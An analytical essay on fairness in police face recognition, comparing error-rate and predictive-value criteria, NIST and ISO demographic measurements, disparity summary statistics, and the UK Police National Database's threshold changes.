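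Whether that is acceptable depends on whose knowledge one starts from. An officer who has received an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is the PPV. Passers-by know they are not wanted, so they want to know the FPIR, the probability that they will trigger an alert anyway. *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness encode the decision-maker's interests, and that researchers should study effects on people's welfare instead. On that view, a condition meant to protect bystanders should start from what bystanders know.

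### What a lopsided error ratio reveals

Hellman agrees that PPV is relevant to what we should believe, and adds that fairness usually concerns how we should act. A doctor may recommend rabies shots for a baby who almost certainly does not have rabies, because the disease is fatal without early treatment. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The right action depends on how harmful each error would be, and a fair system weighs those harms equally for each group.

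Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the two rates were 44.9% and 28.0% for Black defendants, a ratio of 1.6. For white defendants they were 23.5% and 47.7%, a ratio of 0.5.

Hellman doesn't treat unequal ratios as proof of unfairness. Error rates average over people with strong and weak evidence against them, so a group with a higher base rate will tend to have a higher ratio even if officials apply one standard to everybody. Hedden's two rooms have ratios of 3 and 1 without any unfairness. But unequal ratios give officials a reason to check whether their data are biased and whether the system compounds an earlier injustice. A watchlist drawn from arrest records, for instance, may include too many people from a group that police used to arrest on thin evidence.

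Hellman also rejects the legal scholar Aziz Huq's proposal to judge an algorithm by its net effect on a minority as a whole, including the crime victims it protects. Police forces may find this an attractive defence. Hellman gives the example of an exam that gives many well-prepared men low grades. Unprepared men who never sat the exam benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but this does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. By the same reasoning, a fall in burglaries would not settle a complaint from residents whom the cameras keep misidentifying.

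For face recognition, the ratio is useful for detecting when one match threshold balances the two errors differently for different groups. But it cannot serve as the parity criterion, because a group with an FPIR of 0.2% and a miss rate of 20% has the same ratio as a group with 0.1% and 10%, yet experiences both kinds of error twice as often.

### When equal errors leave the harm in place

McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, finds equal error rates appealing because they keep mistakes from falling disproportionately on any group. McNamara also proves that if the true and false positive rates are equal across groups, the gap in how often the system flags each group equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. That difference is 0.89 in the watchlist example, so the gap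 in flag rates is 89% of the gap in base rates. The more accurate the system, the more closely its alerts reproduce the makeup of the watchlist, and equal error rates are no evidence that the right people are on it.

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, builds a method on a similar point. A perfect risk assessment would have equal error rates and equal PPV, but it would still lead courts to jail a larger share of Black defendants, because discrimination has created conditions that raise their risk of offending. Green wants officials to start by asking whether differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the usual criteria are enough. Otherwise, officials should look for reforms that reduce the differences before the decision or make its consequences less harmful, and only then ask whether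 an algorithm would help. In bail, they could offer high-risk defendants support instead of detention. Several places have stopped detaining people for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, with no observed rise in reoffending.

The theorems still hold, although Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness. Equal base rates are a known exception to them, and milder consequences make an unmet criterion matter less but don't satisfy it. Narrowing racial differences in crime will take much longer than a police force has to decide about a camera, but the force can change the consequences of an alert at once. For example, a rule that an alert allows an officer to ask for identification, but not to arrest or search anyone, makes every false alert less harmful. Hedden and Hellman disagree about error rates, but both recommend looking for changes of this kind.

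Some civil liberties groups think these repairs don't address their main objection. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates EFF's position that the technology is too dangerous for police "whether it is fully accurate or not", and that there should be a ban. A flawless system would have equal error rates for everyone but could still give police a record of who attended a protest. The people harmed would be those the system recognised correctly, so a list of errors would not include them. Guariglia also doubts that procedural safeguards work, citing a *Washington Post* investigation that found officers routinely arrest the software's top match without investigating first.

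A supporter of parity can reply that equal performance is necessary but not sufficient for deployment. The Axon board took this position when it left open whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be ethical. The reply works only if the condition is explicitly written that way, because a bare promise to wait "until the system performs equally well" implies that deployment will follow. Anyone who objects to accurate surveillance should make that objection separately, because a better algorithm could defeat a case that rests on unequal errors.

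### Ranking the criteria

If the use itself is acceptable, the writer can rank the criteria instead of demanding them all. An error should rank higher the more harm it does and the more people it reaches, and higher still if those people never chose to use the system. For the uses above, a defensible ranking would be:

| Use | Equalise first | Then consider | Reason for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
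| Passport gate | FNMR | FMR, with a cap for every group | Nearly all travellers are genuine |
| Retrospective search with a threshold | FMR | TPIR | A false match can put an innocent person in jail, and police have other ways to find a suspect |
| Live scanning for suspects | FPIR | TPIR, then PPV | Nearly everyone the camera scans is a bystander |
| Live scanning for missing children | TPIR | FPIR, with a cap for every group | A miss may cost a life, while a false alert need only lead to a brief check |

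A lower-ranked criterion can still carry a requirement if the system can meet it alongside the others. In the watchlist example, the condition could require FPIR and TPIR to be equal across groups, but require PPV only to be at least 50% in each group. Group B's PPV of 34% would not meet that requirement. If the developer cut the FPIR from 0.017% to just under 0.009% for both groups and kept the TPIR at 89%, PPV would reach 50% for group B and 91% for group A.

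The PPVs would still differ widely, which the condition allows because it gives priority to the bystander's risk. Someone who thinks officers need equally reliable alerts can dispute that priority, but would have to explain why unlisted people in group A should face ten times the risk of a false alert to make the alerts equally reliable.

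## Reading NIST's results and summing up differences between groups

Checking whether an algorithm meets a parity condition requires measuring the error that must be equal. NIST is the largest public source of such measurements and publishes dozens of error rates for each algorithm it tests. To use them, a reader needs to know which photographs NIST compared. The reader then has to reduce the rates to one or two numbers and compare these with the tolerance, which is the largest difference the condition still counts as equal.

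### How NIST ran the 2019 study

For the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues tested the algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers arriving at the border. The first three collections mostly follow official portrait standards, but the border pictures do not because staff have to take them quickly in whatever conditions the site allows.

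The mugshot records include race. The other records give only country of birth, so NIST used 24 countries that have had little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable stand-in for race. Developers submitted prototypes, and NIST ran them without modifying or retraining them.

A false match rate depends heavily on how the tester pairs people. Testers used to pair different people at random, so many pairs combined a young woman with an old man, whom almost any algorithm can tell apart. O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2011), in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, measured how much this inflates estimates of accuracy. They combined three leading algorithms and held the false match rate at one in 1,000. With random pairs, the combination recognised 79% of moderately difficult same-person pairs. When the different-person pairs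 were of the same race and sex, they needed a stricter threshold to keep the same false match rate, and the figure fell to 69%. On difficult photographs, it fell from 15% to 8%.

Grother and colleagues therefore also reported false match rates for people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. An algorithm is most likely to confuse such people, and an impostor with a choice of stolen passports would pick one from somebody similar. For each algorithm, NIST compared 442,019 application portraits with 441,517 others, or about 195 billion pairs. It used the threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.00003, or three in 100,000, in a separate run on randomly paired mugshots.

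NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to the study, reports false match rates between people of the same sex, age group and country. For an algorithm called 3divi-003, these rates ranged from about six to about 1,000 in 100,000. Even the lowest, for Poland, Russia and Ukraine, were about twice the nominal rate of three in 100,000.

NIST used one threshold for everyone, as most operators do. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that compare groups' miss rates at the same false positive rate. That method gives each group its own threshold, so the difference in false positives disappears from the results.

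### What the study found

On the application portraits, false positive rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Rates often differed between countries by a factor of 100. But several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces in the training data affect these rates. On American mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and rates for African Americans and Asians were also elevated. On most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Children and the elderly had more than middle-aged people.

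Misses followed a different pattern. The false negative rate varied much more between algorithms, from below 0.5% to above 10%, than between groups, where the gap was usually less than a factor of three. On mugshots, Asians and American Indians had the most misses and Black people the fewest. Grother and colleagues caution that this may reflect the number of years between the two photographs rather than race. On the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the most misses, especially if they were older. On the application portraits, misses were so rare that NIST had trouble measuring any difference between groups.

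The contrast between collections comes from image quality. When NIST set out good practice for mugshots at the FBI's request in the late 1990s, it explicitly considered how to photograph both dark and light skin. An operator can therefore reduce unequal misses with better lighting and cameras. Unequal false positives persist even in excellent portraits, so reducing them usually requires a different algorithm or threshold.

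The differences found in one-to-one comparison mostly appeared in one-to-many searches too, but some search algorithms did not show them. Idemia and NEC, two large suppliers, submitted search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Grother and colleagues also list Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as having stable false positive rates.

These algorithms can do this because a search lets the software compare each score with the scores of other people in the database, whereas a one-to-one comparison gives it only two photographs. One way is to adjust each score in light of the others. Suppose, using invented scores, that the best candidate in a search scores 0.80. If the next 50 candidates all score about 0.75, the face resembles many people in the database, so 0.80 is weak evidence of identity and the algorithm can lower it. If the next 50 score about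 0.40, the best candidate stands out, and the algorithm can leave the score unchanged. When a group's faces tend to score high against one another, this adjustment removes much of the group's excess in false positives.

NIST says the technique stabilises the highest scores given to pairs of different people. A passport gate that compares one face with one photograph cannot use this technique. The word "undetectable" describes the result of one test. NIST's annexes on searches use only mugshots, divided by race and sex, so they give no figures for surveillance footage.

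### Two readings of the same results

Industry bodies and civil liberties groups drew opposite conclusions from the study. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that the most accurate products had "undetectable" differences and that verification error rates were "absolutely low". A briefing from the association (2020) cites *The Critics Were Wrong*, a paper by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. The paper's subtitle describes the best algorithms as "neither racist nor sexist".

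NIST's term "undetectable" is correct for differences between groups in false positives for some search algorithms, including one of the most accurate. It doesn't apply to one-to-one algorithms or most search algorithms. An accurate product can still have detectable differences because, as Grother and colleagues acknowledge, developers who enter NIST's tests compete mainly to reduce misses.

Error rates low enough for unlocking a phone can hide a large difference between groups in a search. Suppose an algorithm compares a person's face separately with each face on a watchlist, and its FMR is 0.001% for one group and 0.1% for another. If the watchlist has 1,000 faces, all from the person's own group, the chance of a false positive is about 1% for someone in the first group and 63% for someone in the second.

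Privacy SOS, on the other side, had called the technology inherently biased against most people. Most algorithms did have more false positives for women, children, the elderly and people of African or Asian descent, who together make up most of the world. But the Chinese algorithms and the stable search algorithms show that the difference is not inherent. The charge also suggests that the same people fare worst on every measure, but on mugshots Black Americans had elevated false positives and the fewest misses.

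Both sides generalise about a technology from results that vary by product. In a NIST news release on the study, Grother said it is "usually incorrect to make statements across algorithms". The study gives no averages over algorithms because such an average would mean as little as the average temperature of Montreal and Miami. The findings justify refusing to assume that any given product treats groups equally, but finding out whether a particular product does so requires figures for that product.

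### The two tables in the current test

NIST now calls the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). NIST's *FRTE Demographics* presents its results for one-to-one algorithms in two tables, last updated in March 2025, with a row for each algorithm. They differ in almost everything that affects an error rate:

| | False positive table | False negative table |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Two high-quality portraits | A medium-quality airport picture and a high-quality portrait |
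| Overall FMR at the threshold | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |
| Groups | Five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes | Regions of birth only |
| Pairs | Different people of the same sex, age group and region | The same person twice |

The false negative table uses a stricter threshold than the false match table, so a buyer who takes the worst FMR from one and the worst FNMR from the other has combined error rates that no single threshold produces. At the looser threshold, the system would miss fewer matches than the buyer's figures show, and at the stricter one it would make fewer false matches. The buyer also can't assume that the ratio between groups is the same at both thresholds, because ratios and gaps can move in different directions as the threshold rises.

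In 2019, Grother and colleagues said that reports must give both error rates for each group at the threshold in use. The current tables do not meet this requirement. The false negative table also has no breakdown by sex or age, so it cannot show whether an algorithm fails to match women or the elderly more often. Anyone setting a parity condition for a passport gate that prioritizes FNMR and covers age and sex needs data from another source.

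NIST's handling of failures is another reason to read both error rates together. If an algorithm cannot make a template from a photograph, NIST gives every comparison with that photograph a score of zero, which adds misses and removes false matches. A group whose photographs often fail will therefore seem to have a lower false match rate.

### Five measures and what they hide

With five regions, five age groups and two sexes, the false positive table rests on 50 rates for each algorithm. NIST publishes the best and worst of them and several summaries. For n groups with error rates r₁ to rₙ, let m be the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. The geometric mean, g, is the nth root of all the rates multiplied together. The summaries are:

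- Worst over best: the highest rate divided by the lowest.
- Worst over arithmetic mean: the highest rate divided by m.
- Worst over geometric mean: the highest rate divided by g.
- Mean absolute log ratio: (1/n) × Σ |log₁₀(rᵢ/g)|, the average distance from g on a scale where one unit is a factor of ten.
- Gini coefficient: n/(n − 1) × ΣᵢΣⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| ÷ (2n²m). Economists use it to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if one group has all the errors.

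The formula for the Gini coefficient given here comes from *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022). NIST's page describes the coefficient as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean. That description leaves out the 2 in the denominator, so following it would double the result. Anyone comparing Gini figures from two sources should check which formula each one used.

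Take four groups with invented FMRs of 1, 2, 4 and 32 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean is 9.75 and the geometric mean is 4, because 1 × 2 × 4 × 32 = 256 and the fourth root of 256 is 4. The worst rate is therefore 32 times the best, 3.3 times the arithmetic mean and 8 times the geometric mean. The mean absolute log ratio is 0.45, which means that a typical group differs from the geometric mean by a factor of 2.8. The Gini coefficient is 0.81. The table compares this system with three variations on it:

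| System | FMR per 100,000 | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ arithmetic mean | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Mean absolute log ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 4, 32 | 32 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Ten times worse for everyone | 10, 20, 40, 320 | 32 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Three groups at the worst rate | 1, 32, 32, 32 | 32 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Best group improved | 0.01, 2, 4, 32 | 3,200 | 3.4 | 25 | 1.05 | 0.86 |

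None of the five measures reflects the overall level of error, so the second system scores the same as the original while producing ten times as many false matches. A condition that uses any of these measures also needs a limit on the error rate.

In the third system, two groups are much worse off than in the original and nobody is better off. Worst over best stays the same because it depends only on the highest and lowest rates. Three other measures show an improvement, because the badly served groups raise the mean, which makes their own rate look more normal. If a regulator allowed a worst rate of up to three times the geometric mean, the third system would pass and the original would fail.

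The fourth system is at least as good as the original for every group, yet it is less equal by all five measures. If the best group had no false matches, the reader could not calculate worst over best, worst over geometric mean or the log ratio, because each would require dividing by zero. The more finely a tester divides people into groups, the more likely it is that some group will have no errors.

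The log ratio also counts a group that does unusually well as heavily as one that does unusually badly. Rates of 0.5, 4, 8 and 16 would score 0.45, the same as the original, even though the worst group would have half as many false matches.

NIST discussed these problems in Interagency Report 8429, a 2022 draft on summarising differences between groups. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST found no measure ideal but treated worst over geometric mean as the leading candidate. Almost every algorithm scored between 1 and 2 for misses, while scores for false matches ran from just over 6 to more than 300.

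Biometric Update also reports that one supplier, Corsight AI, used its July 2022 result to announce an equal false match rate for men and women across the Black and white test groups. Its privacy officer said the case against the technology's fairness was "frozen in time". On NIST's measure, the miss rate for Corsight's worst group was only 1% above the geometric mean, but the false match rate for its worst group was nearly 21 times the geometric mean. The company's statement and NIST's figure can both be true, because the company chose a few groups to compare, while NIST's measure is based on the worst of all the groups in the test.

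NIST's current table also has columns that compare named groups, such as people born in East Africa with people born in Eastern Europe, or women with men. Unlike the five summaries, these columns show which group is worse off. But they are also averages, so if women have ten times the men's rate in one region and a tenth of it in another, the two ratios cancel out and the column shows 1, as it would if the rates were equal. A reader who wants to know how the worst-served group fares should start with the worst FMR, which NIST prints next to the best, and use the summaries to see how unusual it is.

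### Single scores for both kinds of error

Some researchers have combined false matches and misses into one score. Howard and colleagues tested two such scores on NIST's mugshot results for 126 algorithms and proposed a third. Each has a weight, α, between 0 and 1, that sets how much false matches count relative to misses.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses differences:

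FDR = 1 − [α × (worst FMR − best FMR) + (1 − α) × (worst FNMR − best FNMR)]

A score of 1 is perfectly equal. NIST's Inequity Rate (IR) uses ratios, and its best score is also 1, but higher scores are worse:

IR = (worst FMR ÷ best FMR)^α × (worst FNMR ÷ best FNMR)^(1 − α)

Howard and colleagues proposed GARBE, a weighted average of the Gini coefficients for FMR and FNMR, where 0 is the best score.

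Give the four groups from the original example FNMRs of 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 3%, and set α to 0.5. The table shows what happens if the worst group's FMR then becomes ten times higher, rising from 32 to 320 in 100,000:

| | FDR | IR | GARBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst FMR of 32 in 100,000 | 0.990 | 9.8 | 0.55 |
| Worst FMR of 320 in 100,000 | 0.988 | 31 | 0.63 |

The FDR hardly changes because false match rates are so much smaller than miss rates that differences between groups' false match rates barely affect the sum. Howard and colleagues found the same in the real data. More than 95% of algorithms had an FDR between 0.9 and 1, and false matches typically made up half of the penalty only once α was above 0.99. Someone who set α to 0.5 expecting both errors to count equally would in effect measure only misses.

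The IR responds to both errors, but it has no upper limit and cannot be calculated if any group has an error rate of zero. GARBE avoids both problems. It is the only one of the three to meet all of Howard and colleagues' criteria for a usable measure, although they drew up those criteria alongside GARBE. They also point out that a tester can cheat by merging groups. If three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, the Gini coefficient is 0.25, but merging the first two makes the counts 10 and 10 and the coefficient zero. They recommend that testers always state which groups they used and how large each was.

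Equality alone is a poor basis for choosing an algorithm, since software that rejects every pair of photographs treats all groups identically. Howard and colleagues therefore plotted GARBE against the overall miss rate and kept only the algorithms that no other algorithm beat on both, which left nine of 126. One of the nine, didiglobalface-001, had the lowest miss rate, at 0.22%, but a GARBE of 0.54, near the unequal end of a range from 0.17 to 0.62. Another, intellifusion-001, had a miss rate of 0.38% and a GARBE of 0.37. These results contradict the claim that the best algorithms have negligible differences between groups, at least if "best" means fewest misses.

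A more basic drawback of using a merged score as a parity condition is that it lets a small gap in misses offset a large gap in false matches. Someone who has ranked the errors by harm has already rejected that tradeoff. Separate limits on FMR and FNMR preserve the ranking.

### The international standard

The International Organization for Standardization published rules for this kind of test in October 2024, as ISO/IEC 19795-10. The standard allows both differences and ratios for comparing two groups (ISO, 2024). For more than two groups, it includes the Gini coefficient and the worst error rate divided by the geometric mean.

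Vemury and Howard (2022) listed merged scores as "now deprecated" in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, a talk on the 2022 draft of the standard. The published version covers these scores only in an annex that sets no requirements. The same talk listed the problem of groups with zero errors as unsolved.

Much of the standard covers what testers must do before they begin. They must write a test plan that names the groups, the error rates, the measure of difference and the size of difference that would matter. This makes it harder to choose a flattering measure or merge inconvenient groups after seeing the results. Testers should also not infer someone's ethnicity or gender from the face photograph under test, because a distorted lens could then affect both the group they assign and the match score. For sex, ISO requires a DNA test or the person's own statement.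 Howard and colleagues note that law enforcement officers assigned the labels for NIST's mugshots.

ISO/IEC 19795-10 sets no limit on differences between groups, leaving regulators and buyers to decide how much difference is acceptable on one of its measures. A supplier that has tested its product to the standard has therefore shown that it measured the differences properly, but those differences could be any size. ISO marked the standard for revision in January 2025, three months after publishing it.

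### What a NIST result cannot settle for one site

NIST tests algorithms, which are only one part of the system an operator runs, along with cameras, a database and people. Grother and colleagues did not use surveillance video or pictures from the internet, and they did not study how travellers and cameras interact. They summarise an earlier experiment in which Cook and colleagues photographed 525 volunteers and got markedly different pictures of the same people from different devices. Differences between groups also changed with the time between photographs. Women's same-person scores fell below men's when the pictures were up to four years apart, so a supplier's demonstration with photographs taken on the same day may be a poor guide to how a gate that reads old passports will perform.

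NIST's current page gives two examples of how conditions at a site can create differences between groups. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera that staff never adjust for height will photograph very tall and very short people at an angle. Either fault raises misses for the people it affects, regardless of the algorithm's results in the table.

In face recognition, false positives depend on the makeup of the local database as well as its size. With fingerprints and irises, researchers widely believe that only size matters, because two people are equally likely to match falsely whatever groups they belong to. The FRTE table gives an operator only part of the information needed to work out the effect of makeup, because it covers only pairs from the same group. False matches between groups are not always rare. For example, NIST's fuller charts show appreciable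 rates between young men and young women.

NIST did not test the people who review the candidate matches a system returns. Grother and colleagues cite studies in which human reviewers performed poorly or varied greatly in ability, and in which accuracy depended on the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person in the photograph. A reviewer who is worse at telling apart faces from one group could reintroduce a difference in error rates that the algorithm had removed. When a reviewer makes the final decision, a parity condition based on NIST's figures covers only the software's errors.

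## Setting the match threshold: the UK Police National Database

British police forces share a collection of custody photographs and search it with one algorithm. The government commissioned a test of that algorithm at several match thresholds. In 2024, police chiefs raised the threshold, then lowered it a month later. Outsiders can therefore compare the error rates for each group with the police's choice, although the police have not disclosed the threshold they use.

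The photographs are in the Police National Database (PND), which forces use to share intelligence. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the PND holds about 19 million custody images, and police run about 25,000 face searches a month. The searches are retrospective and typically use pictures from CCTV, phones, doorbell cameras or social media. If the operator thinks one of the returned images shows the right person, an investigating officer reviews the match and should look for other evidence before acting on it.

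Some forces search far more than others. In the year to March 2024, the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches and Police Scotland ran 3,813, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*.

### How the laboratory tested the algorithm

The algorithm comes from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tested it with photographs of 401 volunteers (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, NPL, 2025). The volunteers were actors and extras, plus a group of police cadets under 18. Staff took custody-style pictures of them, and also photographed them with a smartphone of the kind an officer might carry and with an ordinary digital camera. Together with selfies the volunteers took, this produced 3,914 pictures.

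The laboratory put one custody-style picture of each volunteer into a database with about 180,000 real custody images. It searched with the volunteers' remaining 3,513 pictures to test cases in which the right person was in the database. It then searched with all 3,914 pictures, leaving out the volunteer's own reference picture each time, so that any match would be false.

The database held about 30,000 images from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White women and men. "Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background, not the East Asians who had high false positive rates in NIST's tests. The groups are the same size, so no group has more false positives just because it has more images in the database. Most false candidates also came from the same group as the person in the search picture. FPIR in this test is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the false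 match rate within each group, which is the rate to equalise first in a retrospective search.

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but every search for an absent person then returns wrong faces. With a threshold, the results were as follows:

| Match threshold | TPIR, Asian | TPIR, Black | TPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, White |
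|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9 there are no false positives in any group, but the system misses 13.1% of the Black people it should find, compared with 8.7% of White people and 2.1% of Asian people. At 0.8 it finds almost everybody it should, at nearly equal rates across groups, but the false positives fall almost entirely on Asian and Black people. None of the five settings exactly equalises both the true positive and false positive rates.

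Error rates among Black people also differed greatly between women and men. At 0.8, FPIR was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9, the system missed 17.0% of Black men and 9.9% of Black women. A force that raised the threshold to reduce false matches for Black women would therefore lose more true matches for Black men than for any other group. FPIR also varied with age. At 0.8, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

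### How the choice of measure decides the verdict

Suppose a regulator wants to know which setting treats Black and White people most equally. The ratio between their FPIRs and the gap between them give opposite answers:

| Match threshold | FPIR, Black | FPIR, White | Ratio | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 4.4 | 39.4 |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 9.9 | 21.3 |
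| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 138 | 5.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | cannot be calculated | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | cannot be calculated | 0.0 |

If the parity condition allows one group's rate to be up to ten times another's, the algorithm passes at thresholds of 0.70 and 0.75 and fails at 0.80. The results reverse if the condition instead allows a gap of up to ten percentage points.

The two measures diverge because very high scores between different people are much rarer among White people. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the White FPIR by a factor of almost 300 and the Black FPIR by a factor of about nine, so the ratio rises sharply. But the change removes about 455 false positives per 1,000 searches for Black people who are not in the database, compared with 116 per 1,000 for White people. Black people therefore gain more in absolute terms, even though the ratio makes the system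 look far less fair. A regulator who used the ratio alone would choose 0.70, even though more than half of the searches for Black people who are not in the database return a false positive at that threshold.

The ratio of 138 is also uncertain. The White FPIR at 0.80 is 0.04%, and the National Physical Laboratory gives it a standard error of 0.04%. One would expect a standard error as large as the rate if a single volunteer accounted for all the White false positives. One more White volunteer with a single false positive would roughly double the White rate and reduce the ratio to about 70. Black people would still have many more false positives than White people, but the exact ratio is too uncertain to base a rule on.

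The same problem affects misses. At a match threshold of 0.9, the system found Black people 89% as often as Asian people but missed them six times as often. At 0.8, it missed White people about twice as often as Asian people, although the gap was only 0.7 of a percentage point. Anyone setting a tolerance as a ratio therefore has to specify whether it applies to the people found or the people missed.

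The laboratory used a looser standard than either table suggests. It considers a system equitable if groups do not differ, or if the differences are either not statistically significant or inconsequential in actual use for the people concerned. At a threshold of 0.85, the differences in FPIR were not statistically significant, though a test with 60 Black women can easily miss a real difference. The standard sets no numerical limit for "inconsequential", so two testers could reach different verdicts on the same results. The laboratory reported that the Cognitec algorithm wrongly returned some groups more often than others, but did not give the algorithm an overall pass or fail.

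### The effect of whom the police search for

The risk to an innocent person in the database depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. The laboratory separated the two effects by asking which groups the top false candidates came from, first if police searched equally often for all six groups, and then if their searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.7, with each group's share of those arrests for comparison:

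| Group | Share of top false candidates, equal searches | Share of top false candidates, searches follow arrests | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Asian men | 19% | 27% | 7.2% |
| Black women | 37% | 9% | 1.0% |
| Black men | 12% | 16% | 8.6% |
| White women | 8% | 14% | 13.3% |
| White men | 4% | 29% | 69.2% |

When each group is searched equally often, Black women account for 37% of the top false candidates and White men for 4%. When searches are in proportion to arrests, White men account for 29% and Black women for 9%, with the same software and threshold. The chance that a search for someone who isn't in the database returns anyone falls from 34% to 13%, because most searches are for White men, whom the algorithm seldom confuses with others. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the search pictures can affect fairness more than bias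 in the algorithm does.

The six groups in the test database are the same size, so these shares also show roughly how one person's risk compares across groups. If searches have the same demographic mix as arrests, a White man in the database is about three times as likely as a Black woman to come up as the top false match. Police arrest about 68 White men for every Black woman, so if the software confused both groups equally often, the White man's risk would be dozens of times the Black woman's. Black women make up 1% of arrests but 9% of top false candidates, and most of that excess comes from the algorithm.

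Software with equal error rates across groups would still burden them unequally, though the finding does not excuse biased software. Black people were 4.0% of the population of England and Wales in the 2021 census but 9.6% of the people in these arrest figures, so a police force whose searches follow arrests will expose Black people in the database to more searches than their share of the population suggests. A parity condition that covers only error rates will not detect this disparity.

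### Why the police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report this account in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates British police forces. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

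The NPCC accepted that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but argued that it had made the system much less useful. According to the documents, forces said that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Pete Fussey, a professor and former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time.

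The system may have lost less than three-quarters of its value when the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, because a possible match may be the wrong person. The Cognitec test allows a rough estimate of how many searches returned only wrong people. If the NPCC raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 and real searches behaved like those in the test, the higher setting would have kept about 93% of the searches that returned the right person. Only 14 searches in 100 returned anyone at that setting, so at most about 15 in 100 could have returned the right person before. At least about 41 of the original 56 would therefore have returned only wrong faces.

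The police could fairly object that real searches differ from the test. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while a CCTV still may be blurred or show a face at an angle, so a high threshold would discard more true matches than it did in the test. To show how much the change harmed investigations, the police would need to count how many of the lost matches had led to a confirmed identification. The only figure in the reported case for the reversal is the number of searches that return a face, which does not measure this.

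The police also had an option between the two extremes, at least for good photographs. In the test, the system found 97.4% of the people in the database at a threshold of 0.85, compared with 99.0% at 0.8, while the overall FPIR fell from 2.7% at 0.8 to 0.2% at 0.85.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was now in use. But the Home Office states that at the police's operational setting the algorithm returned the true match in over 99% of the test searches. In the laboratory's figures, TPIR is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and higher at lower thresholds, so the police setting is probably about 0.8 or below. In that range, false positive rates differ greatly between groups. At 0.8, FPIR is 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women, which is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the differences as affecting some groups "in a limited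 set of circumstances".

The true rates on the PND are unknown. The database holds about a hundred times as many images as the test database, so FPIR at any given threshold should be higher than in the test unless the software compensates. Police ran more than half a million PND face searches between 2018 and 2024. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches by November 2025, but nobody has counted the people police questioned after a wrong match.

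The Home Office had some warning before 2024. It upgraded the search algorithm in 2021, and its own tests in 2022 found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one. Wilding and Boffey report that the same tests found more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups.

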